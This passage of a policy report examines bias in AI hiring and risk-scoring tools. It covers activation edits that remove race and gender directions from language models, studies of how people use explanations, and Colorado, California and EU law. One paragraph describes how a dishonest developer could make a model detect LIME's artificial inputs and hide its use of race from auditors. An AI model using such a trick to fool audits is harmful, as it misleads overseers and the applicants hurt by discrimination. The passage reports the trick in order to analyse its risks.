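Some irrelevant influences on screening models have nothing to do with protected groups. According to *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), candidates who used the screening model itself to write their résumé summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that models better at picking strong candidates did not necessarily give stable answers when only the presentation changed.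 Comparing results for men and women would not reveal either problem, and neither would a rejection letter that cited the other candidate's clear communication.

### Correcting bias inside the model

Racial gaps can remain even when names are deleted from résumés. Karvonen and Marks also found them when they removed the names and left only membership of a college's alumni network as a clue to race. The models favoured candidates linked to two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse (which Derek Mobley's résumé also listed), over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports that models could identify ethnicity and gender almost perfectly from languages, hobbies, activities and volunteering. An employer who deleted all of these details would also lose information that might be relevant to the job.

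Karvonen and Marks instead changed the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that it calculates at each layer as it processes text. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on many texts about people in each of two groups, such as Black and white people, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages *r*₁ and *r*₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much it normally varies, then scale the whole list to length 1. This gives a direction, *u*, along which the model's activations for the two groups differ.
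3. Measure how far each group's average lies along that direction, and take the midpoint: *b* = ½(*r*₁·*u* + *r*₂·*u*).
4. When the model reads a new résumé, move every activation *v* to the midpoint along that direction and leave the rest of it alone: *v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers and the direction for race corresponded to the first. If that number averaged 3 for white candidates and 1 for Black candidates, the midpoint would be 2. Activations of (2.6, 5) and (1.2, 5) would both become (2, 5). The second number, which might reflect experience, would stay the same. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer and for every piece of text.

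The remaining gaps in the four edited open models were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The directions came from invented scenarios about loans, jobs and similar decisions, but they also worked on real résumés and on the college affiliations, which suggests that the edit affected something more general than the names. Deleting the direction without moving activations to a midpoint had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

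The edit had some side effects. The table shows each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge, and the share of candidates it accepted in the realistic hiring test.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
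| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The edit reduced general ability only slightly, except in Gemma-3 12B, whose acceptance rate also rose by 13.5 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting the bias, but this increase looks too large for that explanation. Raising everyone to the level of the most favoured group would add about half the racial gap and half the gender gap to the average rate, or roughly 11 points at most. The edit probably made the model more lenient in general. An employer would have to reset the standard for acceptance afterwards and check that the model still picked the better candidates, which MMLU does not measure.

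The method also works only for traits that someone has thought to label. Karvonen and Marks covered race (Black and white) and gender (male and female), but not age or disability, two of the traits at issue in the Workday case. Addressing the unexpected preference for Spanish speakers would have required a separate direction.

A model's activations can reveal demographic differences that its decisions do not show. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a direction linked to a person's expertise in the activations of three small models. Shifting activations against this direction cut one model's hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%, so the direction affected decisions. The researchers also report that a person's position along it could vary with demographic traits even where the outputs showed no gap. Developers might be able to use such differences to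 predict that bias could emerge in a new setting. Karvonen and Marks tried to make such predictions, but their results were inconsistent.

Tools for inspecting a model's internals can also miss bias. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of mortgage decisions, found that changing activations along a direction associated with race altered the model's decisions. But a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for splitting activations into separate features, found no feature for race, perhaps because the information was spread over many features. An auditor who had used only the autoencoder might have cleared the model.

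"Interpretability" therefore covers two very different things in this kind of hiring software: explanations written for people and access to the model's internals. The explanations failed to show the bias, while access to the internals helped researchers remove it. Testing the model from the outside with paired résumés was enough to discover the bias. The edit did not make the model interpretable, because the researchers located two directions without learning how the model evaluates experience or skill.

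If Deepak and colleagues' rule allowed an employer to drop the model's written reasons for the sake of fairness, a regulator looking for discrimination would lose little. An applicant might lose more, because a reason such as "no nursing licence" can expose a misread résumé. But giving up access to the model's internals would make it harder to achieve the fairness that the rule protects. An employer that rents a closed commercial model already lacks this access. It can run paired tests on its own prompts, but only the model's developer can make the edit.

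## Experiments on explanations and on what people prefer

In the hiring experiments, the language models' explanations omitted race and gender. But even an accurate explanation helps correct unfairness only if the reader notices the unfairness and acts on it. If judges and recruiters reliably did so, interpretable systems would become fairer in use, and institutions would less often have to choose between fairness and interpretability. Researchers have tested whether volunteers do this, and have separately asked the public which values matter most.

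### Explanations that mention race

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 online workers in the United States to judge predictions of reoffending. They trained a simple model on the Broward County data behind the COMPAS dispute and, unlike COMPAS, gave it race as an input. Each participant saw six cases, with one of four kinds of explanation:

- the weight of each factor in the model
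- the share of past defendants in each category, such as an age band, who had the predicted outcome
- the changes to this person's details that would have reversed the prediction
- the share of past defendants with the same details who had the predicted outcome.

Some participants saw predictions from a second version of the model, trained on data the researchers had adjusted to reduce the influence of race. People rated this version fairer. They also rated predictions less fair if they would have been different for someone of another race. Explanations that showed what would have reversed the prediction were best at exposing these cases. In one, participants read that a man called Nolan would have had a low-risk prediction if he had been white.

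However, this kind of explanation lowered fairness ratings only among people who already thought it unfair to use race. About a third of the participants thought using race was fair or had no strong view, and they rated the original model no less fair than the adjusted one. People can learn from an explanation that a model uses race, but they still judge its fairness by their own standards.

The type of explanation that worked best also missed most of the effect of race. In the original model, being Black multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by about 1.19. This could reverse a prediction only if the person's estimated risk was within about four percentage points of 50%, which was true of 23 people, or roughly 2% of the test cases. Race affected everyone else's score too, but changing it would not have reversed their prediction, so the explanation would not mention it. Dodge and colleagues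 deliberately included two cases in which race was decisive among each participant's six, but a judge reading explanations of ordinary cases would rarely see one.

### Changing which mistakes people make

Rating a prediction as unfair is different from correcting it. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Software suggested an answer, and its mistakes followed stereotypes, such as labelling female professors as teachers.

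Some participants saw only the suggestions. Others also saw highlighted words that had influenced the model, which were gendered words for one group and job-relevant words for another. The researchers had trained two models to produce these explanations, but both made the same suggestions, so their results were equally biased.

Participants who saw gendered words highlighted thought the software less fair, and rejected more of its suggestions, than those who saw job-related words. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary of the research, reports a difference in rejection rates of 4.5 percentage points. But the extra rejections were no more accurate, and neither kind of explanation helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones or made their decisions more accurate overall.

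The explanations did change the gap in error rates between men and women. People who saw gendered words countered the stereotypes, for example by labelling more women as professors, which narrowed the gap. People who saw job-related words followed the stereotyped suggestions more often, which widened it.

A gap can narrow without any improvement in accuracy. Suppose the software labels 20 women as teachers and 10 of them are really professors. A reviewer who suspects bias but cannot tell which labels are wrong picks 10 of the women at random and relabels them as professors. On average, this corrects five mistakes and creates five new ones. Ten women still have the wrong label, but only five of them are professors mislabelled as teachers. An employer that measured only how often it overlooked qualified women would count this as a success.

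The participants also seem to have judged fairness mainly by whether the software used gendered words. This is a poor test, because other inputs can stand in for gender, as they did in the Swiss job-training tree. An institution could make a biased system look fairer by showing people job-related inputs.

### Showing people how biased the software is

A more direct approach is to show decision-makers a measure of the software's bias, which resembles the "interpretability for fairness" that Deepak and colleagues proposed. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 Americans who had to grant or deny parole. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with the software's recommendation, and some with the recommendation and a chart. The chart showed the size and direction of the software's racial bias and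 how much each factor contributed to it.

Daish and colleagues measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, and between men and women. These gaps were smallest when people had the chart, and the researchers concluded that the chart made decisions fairer. But participants made more decisions in that condition, and chance produces smaller gaps when there are more decisions. The last column of the table gives the average gap to expect if everyone treated all groups alike and were right 60% of the time, which is about the accuracy in the experiment.

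| Condition | Decisions per person | Racial gap in accuracy | Gap between men and women | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 8 | 27 points | 24 points | 27 points |
| Recommendation | 16 | 17 points | 17 points | 19 points |
| Recommendation and chart | 32 | 11 points | 11 points | 14 points |

The researchers ran a simulation before the experiment and judged that the different numbers of decisions would not matter. But the gaps they found in each condition are no larger than chance would produce, so the experiment is very weak evidence that the chart reduced bias. A fair test would give people the same number of decisions each time.

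The recommendations were right only half the time by design, and the researchers generated the charts at random, so participants could not have used either to find the correct answer. The chart lowered the system's average usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100. When the researchers asked about the charts, participants correctly identified the size of the bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

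### Explanations that reassure people or hide bias

In the doctoral thesis *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making*, Schöffer (2023), who led the professor-and-teacher experiment, reviewed common claims that explanations make decisions fairer and found that many lacked theoretical or experimental support. In one of the thesis's experiments, people tended to view a system more favourably when they had more information about it. Schöffer warns that a dishonest designer could use this to win trust for a bad system.

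Schoeffer and colleagues cite research by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations that conveyed nothing about the software could produce about as much trust as real ones. If an employer surveys applicants and finds that they like its explanations, it has therefore learned little about whether the explanations are true.

Developers can also make an explanation tool conceal discrimination. Popoola and Sheppard's survey of more than 300 publications, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), cites work by Slack and colleagues on deceiving LIME and SHAP, two popular tools that estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. LIME, for example, makes many altered copies of a case and measures how the model's output changes. Some copies are unlike any real person, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience. A dishonest developer could program the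 model to recognise such copies and ignore race when judging them, but still use race for real applicants. LIME's explanation would then wrongly indicate that race did not matter.

Even an honest developer may not be able to show with such tools that a model reasons fairly. Popoola and Sheppard define reasoning as fair if people with the same relevant details get the same explanations, whatever their group. A lender that approves two applicants with identical finances would still fail this test if its model counted debt more heavily against one because of her group. According to Popoola and Sheppard, after-the-fact explanations cannot certify that this never happens. Records show how a model treated people in each group, but not how it would have treated the same person in a different group. Working that out requires assumptions about how group membership affects a person's other details.

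This is a good reason to distrust a vendor who offers such an explanation as proof of fairness. It is a much weaker objection to interpretable models, whose workings people can read directly.

### People who follow biased advice

Employers and agencies often say that a person makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested in 2025 how far this protects applicants. They had 528 online participants choose three of five résumés for an interview, with four minutes for each job. Two qualified candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, included to check that participants were paying attention. The researchers simulated the software's advice to control its bias.

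These are the results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager:

| Advice from the software | White share of recommended candidates | Chance that a participant chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately favours other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Recommends only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
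| Recommends only other candidates | 0% | 9% |

People treated the groups equally when they worked without software, but they reproduced the bias of moderately biased software almost exactly. When the bias was extreme, they resisted it slightly but still followed it about nine times in ten.

People were also poor judges of how much they relied on the software's advice. When the software recommended only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, even participants who called the advice poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates. Those who said the advice was unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when extreme advice matched racial stereotypes about the job, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. New York City's audit law relies on this kind of judgement when it lets employers decide whether they need an audit.

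The experiment probably overstates how far recruiters follow bad advice. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the advice never meant hiring someone worse. The participants also had no stake in the result. But many applicants for a popular job have similar qualifications, and a recruiter in a hurry may well let the software choose between them. Judges have more time and often depart from the risk scores they are given, so the finding applies less clearly to courts.

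The researchers also had people take a test of their unconscious racial associations before they chose. This seemed to increase choices that went against stereotypes by up to 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The experiment did not test whether explaining the advice would help. Since people followed biased advice so closely, employers cannot count on recruiters to correct a tool's bias and have good reason to test the tool before recruiters use it.

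All these experiments involved predictions or judgements about strangers. The participants had only the details on the screen, so even with an explanation they had little to check the software against. Somebody whose benefit an agency has miscalculated, like Marie Noon, can check the decision much better because she knows her own circumstances. The experiments are therefore evidence against relying on explanations to help officials and recruiters correct bias, but they provide little evidence on whether explanations help people challenge decisions about themselves.

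### What people say they would choose

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the United States, each about software for either prison sentencing, hiring, mortgages or medical insurance. In some questions, people weighed fairness against accuracy, the privacy of the people in the training data, or resistance to manipulation. No question compared fairness with interpretability, so the survey cannot show which one people would prioritize.

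The table shows the majority choice in each setting. One privacy question was about the risk that an employee could find out whether a particular person's sensitive record was in the data, and the other was about the risk that an employee could estimate how many women were in it.

| Fairness against | Prison sentencing | Hiring | Mortgages | Medical insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy, 80% | Accuracy, 68% | Accuracy, 75% | Accuracy, 78% |
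| Privacy of a person's record | Fairness, 63% | Fairness, 76% | Privacy, 60% | Privacy, 54% |
| Privacy of the number of women | Fairness, 73% | Fairness, 67% | Privacy, 57% | Privacy, 56% |
| Resistance to manipulation | Resistance, 60% | Fairness, 51% | Resistance, 67% | Resistance, 55% |

Only about 97 people answered each question in each setting, so most of these percentages could be off by nearly 10 points. The differences between settings were statistically significant only for the privacy questions. These differences may partly reflect the kind of record involved, which was a criminal background for hiring and mental health for insurance. Some participants thought employers ought to know about criminal records. But the pattern was the same when the secret was the number of women, so the setting probably mattered too.

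The preference for accuracy is limited evidence against putting fairness first, because the choice was unusual. Its two extremes were hiring software that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct, and software that favoured nobody but gave a "highly incorrect" chance of being hired. Real institutions can often make a system fairer with a much smaller loss of accuracy, as the Swiss and Catalan studies found. People who refuse to make a system highly inaccurate for the sake of fairness might still accept a small loss.

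Hair colour may also have made the bias seem harmless. Bosri and colleagues chose hair colour to keep existing racial and gender stereotypes out of the answers, and described bias as favouring a group rather than harming one. One participant wrote that "favoring one group is better than marginalizing the group". But when jobs are limited, favouring some applicants means rejecting others.

Many participants did not see accuracy and fairness as opposites. They thought it unfair to overcharge a low-risk customer or keep someone in prison because of a wrong prediction. Some of those who chose accuracy may therefore have been choosing fair treatment of individuals over equality between groups.

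The survey did not test interpretability, but some participants raised it unprompted. One in the sentencing group worried that a risk assessment would be hard to understand, "hindering transparency and the ability to appeal an unfair decision". Vredenburgh defends explanation on similar grounds.

### How far these preferences should guide design

Surveys can show designers what people worry about, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Bosri and colleagues found that people preferred human decisions to automated ones in every setting except insurance. In hiring, 76% considered human decisions acceptable, while 44% considered automated ones acceptable. But in one of the thesis experiments, Schöffer found that people tended to view automated decisions more favourably than human ones.

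A majority also cannot give up a minority's protection. Four in five participants put accuracy before fairness in sentencing, but most of them will never be sentenced for a crime. Discrimination law exists partly to protect people from treatment that the majority would accept. People at greater risk may see this differently. In the survey, participants from minority groups found automated risk assessment in sentencing less acceptable than other participants did. However, the difference was only just statistically significant, and the researchers had made many such comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

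People's views may be more useful after they have had time to learn about the options. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, asked 26 people with no expertise in AI to assess a credit rating system. Participants chose which traits to protect, picked a fairness measure for each and decided how large a gap to allow. They wanted to protect many traits that the law does not cover, and they chose different measures for different traits. They also set stricter limits than experts usually do. A common standard is a ratio of at least 80% or a gap of no more than 10 percentage points.

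These people seem to care much more about fairness than those in the larger survey, perhaps because they were asked to set a standard of fairness rather than to give up accuracy for it. A group of 26 cannot represent the public, but it can give designers reasons and suggest traits they have overlooked. Amsterdam's Participation Council similarly persuaded the city to leave age out of Smart Check.

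Researchers could also ask participants in such a study to weigh fairness against interpretability in a realistic choice. For example, participants could imagine that they are awaiting trial and will not reoffend, and then choose between two tools. One is a points table that they can check, with a 20% chance of wrongly flagging them. The other is a model that nobody can read, with a 15% chance. Their answers might change if the points table let them correct errors in their records, or if the unreadable model lowered the chance of a wrong flag for one group by raising it for another.

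## Colorado's AI law: from a duty to prevent discrimination to a duty to explain

In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring companies to guard against discrimination by their AI systems and to explain the systems' decisions. Its replacement, passed in May 2026, keeps a duty to explain but drops the duty to guard against discrimination. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both laws.

### The 2024 act

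The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about a person's job, housing, education, loans, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It required developers and the organisations using their systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The act defined this as unlawful differences in treatment or impact that disfavour people because of traits such as race, sex, age, disability or limited proficiency in English.

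Reasonable care is a flexible standard, so the act listed steps that would create a presumption in an organisation's favour. An employer, for example, had to:

- run a programme for finding and reducing risks of discrimination
- complete an impact assessment every year, and within 90 days of any substantial change, covering the system's purpose, data, performance, risks of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce them
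- review each system every year to make sure that it was not discriminating
- tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that it had discriminated.

Developers had to give their customers documents describing how they had tested for discrimination. Organisations with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessment under certain conditions.

The act did not name a fairness measure, so an organisation whose system did well on one measure and badly on another would have had to decide which mattered. It also did not require organisations to use an independent auditor or publish their assessments. The attorney general could ask to see an assessment, but the public could not get it through the state's open records law. New York City's audit law is stricter about publication, but it does not require employers to correct a bad result.

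The 2024 act also required explanations. After an adverse decision, the organisation had to tell the person the principal reasons, how the system contributed, and the type and source of the data. The person could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Colorado later removed the duty to prevent discrimination but kept the duty to explain.

### Why Colorado never enforced it

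Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it, according to Forman, Glasser and Shah in *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* notes that businesses criticised the act's broad requirements for risk management and impact assessments. Legislators postponed its effective date from February to 30 June 2026.

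In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome. It singled out Colorado's law, claiming that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and put part of those states' federal broadband funding at risk.

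The claim about false results has some basis, because equalising error rates between groups with different base rates can make a score less accurate. But the Colorado act covered only unlawful differences, so an accurate score with a justified disparity would not have violated it. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needed a court or Congress to act.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, arguing among other things that the act violated its freedom of speech. The Justice Department joined the case and argued that the act itself was discriminatory because its definition of discrimination left out systems used to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement stopped after xAI sued.

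The lawsuit probably did not cause the change of approach. The governor's working group had already proposed a replacement in March. In *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*, Boudjalis describes the group's draft as a shift from rules about how organisations govern AI to rules about disclosure. The legislature passed a bill along these lines before any court had decided whether the 2024 act was constitutional.

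The new law repeals the 2024 act only from 1 January 2027, six months after that act was due to take effect. But the state did not apply the act's duties in the meantime, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes it as "never implemented".

### The 2026 act

Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in which the output of an automated tool affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. It requires an organisation to:

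- give notice that it uses such a tool, which it can do with a prominent public posting
- send anyone who receives an adverse decision a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role within 30 days
- tell the person how to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
- let the person correct wrong data and ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable"
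- keep records for three years to show that it has complied.

The act omits the risk programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* points out. Developers must still describe a tool's known risks and limitations but no longer have to explain how they tested it for discrimination.

The human reviewer needs training and the authority to change the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence without defaulting to the tool's output. The last condition may be hard to enforce. In the hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, people followed biased advice closely even when they thought it was poor. A reviewer in Colorado would at least have the applicant's objection to consider, which the participants did not have.

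The 2026 act's wording on explanations is weaker than the 2024 act's. The 2024 act explicitly required the principal reasons for a decision, whereas the 2026 act requires a description of the decision and the tool's role, and leaves the details to the attorney general. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) restores the requirement to give reasons. Under this draft, an employer would have to give specific reasons for rejecting an applicant, including any score that was one of them, and could not merely say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards. If the tool had inferred something about the applicant, such as social class from work history and address, the employer would have to disclose the inference and the data behind it.

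An organisation that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision would break the draft rules. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that employers could not use a tool in Colorado if its vendor could not supply reasons for individual results. The rule would affect which models employers choose as well as what they write in letters. This is close to Rudin's proposal to ban some black boxes. However, an employer could still try to comply with after-the-fact explanations, such as a language model's written reasons, even if some were inaccurate.

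Final rules are due by 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The attorney general revised the draft in October, but Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that several provisions still went beyond the statute. A company could make the same objection to the duty to give principal reasons, because the statute does not mention principal reasons.

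### Discrimination remains illegal

The 2026 act removed a duty to prevent discrimination, but Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still imposes liability for it. Neither using an automated tool nor complying with the new act is a defence.

The act clarifies who can be liable. Workday and the applicants suing it disagree over whether a vendor can be, but under Colorado's act both the developer and the organisation using its tool can be liable, and a court divides the fault between them. The developer is liable only if the customer used the tool in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to, and the tool materially influenced the decision. The act also voids most contract terms that would make one party pay for the other's discrimination, so a large vendor generally cannot pass the cost to its customers.

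The risk of losing a lawsuit can encourage employers to test for problems first, but less so when people are unlikely to sue or to be able to prove their case. The 2024 act required a yearly review whether or not anybody had complained.

### Which decisions the two acts cover

Neither act covers bail, sentencing or parole. A defendant in Loomis's position would gain nothing from either, although liberty is at stake.

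Both cover hiring. The 2024 act relaxed some duties for small employers, but the 2026 act has no exemption based on size.

Both acts also cover benefits to some extent. The 2024 act listed "essential government service", while the 2026 act specifically includes public benefits and decisions about eligibility and renewal. The 2026 act's definition of the technology it covers suits benefit calculations better. The 2024 act applied to systems that infer how to produce an output, which might have excluded a fixed formula like Robodebt's. The 2026 act applies to technology that uses computation to produce information for a decision about a person, though it exempts calculators and some spreadsheets.

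However, the exemptions could exclude many of the people who most need an explanation. The act mostly exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, and their contractors. That law treats Medicaid as a health plan, so a Medicaid denial like Marie Noon's may fall outside the act even though the act lists public benefits. Both acts also place their duties on a "person doing business" in Colorado, without stating whether this includes a state agency.

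The 2026 act also exempts activities related to fraud prevention, so it probably would not cover a welfare fraud score like Rotterdam's. The 2024 act covered anti-fraud software if it was a substantial factor in a decision. The exemption excludes from the law the kind of benefit software with the strongest case for group fairness testing.

### One rejected applicant under both acts

Suppose a 55-year-old bookkeeper in Denver applies for a job at a company with 400 employees. The company's software scores her 41 out of 100, mainly because of a three-year gap in her work history, and the recruiter reads only applications that score above 60. Over the year, 45% of applicants under 40 score above 60, but only 27% of those aged 40 and over do, which is 60% of the younger applicants' rate.

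| | 2024 act | 2026 act with the August draft rules |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | A description of the system and its purpose | A notice that the employer uses an automated tool |
| Explanation after rejection | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, and the type and source of data | Principal reasons, the tool's role, her score and the data behind it, within 30 days |
| Correcting mistakes | She can correct wrong data | She can correct wrong data, but not the score |
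| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Duty to check for discrimination | The employer, at least once a year | Nobody |
| Enforcement of the act | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |
| Remedy for discrimination | A lawsuit under existing law | A lawsuit under existing law |

If the gap in her work history is a mistake, she can correct it under either act and ask the company to reconsider. A letter that complies with the 2026 act would tell her more than most employers tell applicants today. It would prove that software had assessed her, and she could also find out who made the tool and perhaps find other people it had rejected.

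The employer would struggle to avoid sending the letter by claiming that the recruiter made the decision. According to Seyfarth, a law firm, the draft rules presume that a score influenced a decision if the outcome matched the score and the decision-maker either saw the score or used it to screen what they saw. The employer could rebut that presumption with evidence that somebody exercised independent judgement.

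But she would not learn from either letter that older applicants pass at 60% of the younger applicants' rate. Under the 2024 act, she would not have seen the employer's assessment, but the employer should have found the gap and either justified or corrected it. She might then have reached the interview without knowing there had been a problem. Under the 2026 act, the employer may never check for the gap. The draft rules allow it to publish the range of scores or other totals, but do not require this.

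If she suspects age discrimination, she can sue, but she will need figures for other applicants. The act requires the employer to keep records that show it complied, but none of the act's duties concerns differences between groups, so those records need not compare groups. Other laws may require the employer to keep applications, but she would probably have to fight in court to get them.

She cannot sue merely because the employer failed to send a letter, since only the attorney general can enforce the act. The legislature provided $46,190 for enforcement in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming the department would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. The act applies for only half of that year, so the budget may grow. But Crenshaw reports that the attorney general's office plans to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", so it is unlikely to pursue an employer over one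 missing letter.

### Arguments about the change

Supporters of the bill argue in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* that people denied a home or a job because of automated technology "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision". They also want people to be able to correct mistakes, and they consider the bill a reasonable compromise with business.

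Supporters of a narrower law could also argue that it is easier to enforce. The attorney general can read a rejection letter and see whether it gives specific reasons, but deciding whether an employer took reasonable care would mean judging its tests and its choice of fairness measure. Procedures also do not guarantee fairness, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check. Since discrimination was already illegal, supporters of the narrower law could argue that the 2024 act mostly added paperwork.

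This argument is weaker for hiring than for benefit calculations. An attorney general can check that a letter exists and is specific, but often cannot tell whether it is accurate without examining the model. Amsterdam's tests did not make Smart Check fair, but they gave the city evidence that helped persuade it to stop. Colorado employers have no duty to collect such evidence.

Businesses think even the narrower law requires too much too soon. The Chamber of Commerce wants the rules to take effect at least a year after their final publication, or in stages. It also wants the state to publish an estimate of the costs. The request for more time is reasonable, since companies may have only weeks to prepare for final rules that determine what their letters must contain. But a long delay would leave Colorado without either the old or the new protections.

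EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other consumer groups called the draft rules a positive step in October but warned that organisations could use some provisions to evade responsibility. Several provisions of the act could allow this. An organisation can refuse human review as commercially unreasonable, or withhold information as a trade secret as long as it tells the person that it is doing so. A developer can withhold information from the organisation on similar grounds. The draft rules would require the developer to give a legal basis and still supply enough information to meet its duties, which would limit such withholding but leave room for dispute.

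### California and the European Union

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a business must generally let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. An employer is exempt from this duty if it uses the tool only to assess how well applicants could do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination, which gives employers a reason to test their tools. California lets a fair and effective tool replace the right to opt out, whereas Deepak and colleagues would let fairness replace an ordinary explanation. But the California rules apply only to businesses above certain sizes, and only to decisions made without real human involvement, so they may not affect an employer whose recruiters properly review each result.

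The European Union requires both prevention and explanation. Its AI Act classifies many systems used in hiring, public benefits and the prediction of reoffending as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to prevent and reduce those biases, and use sufficiently representative data. Smart Check's training data would have been clearly open to question under this rule, because it came from people whom somebody already suspected.

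Article 10 also lets developers use sensitive information, such as ethnicity, to detect bias if they meet strict conditions. Developers cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. But the article governs data rather than results, and it sets no limit on how much results can differ between groups.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by many high-risk systems a right to learn the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. European data protection law already contains a related right, which the EU's Court of Justice interpreted in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit too low. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into that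 result.

The court thought that giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she had to be able to understand the explanation. It suggested that a company might explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This could help someone find a mistake, but it is a poor way to detect discrimination, because explanations of this kind missed most of the effect of race in the experiment by Dodge and colleagues.

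The judges were stricter about secrecy than the Wisconsin court in Loomis. Under their ruling, a company that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests. The Dutch judges in the SyRI case did not have access to such information. Colorado's act lets a company withhold a trade secret after notifying the person, without submitting it to anyone for review.

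The European right mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. A job applicant might therefore have a claim if a recruiter rejected them largely because of a vendor's score, but probably not if the recruiter considered their application carefully.

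In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems in these fields, including those in Article 10, from August 2026 to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, but it depends on the same definition of a high-risk system, so it may have little effect before then. Until then, job applicants in Europe can rely on discrimination law and the existing right to an explanation. Data protection law also requires organisations to assess risky uses of personal data in advance, but does not specifically require them to compare results between groups.
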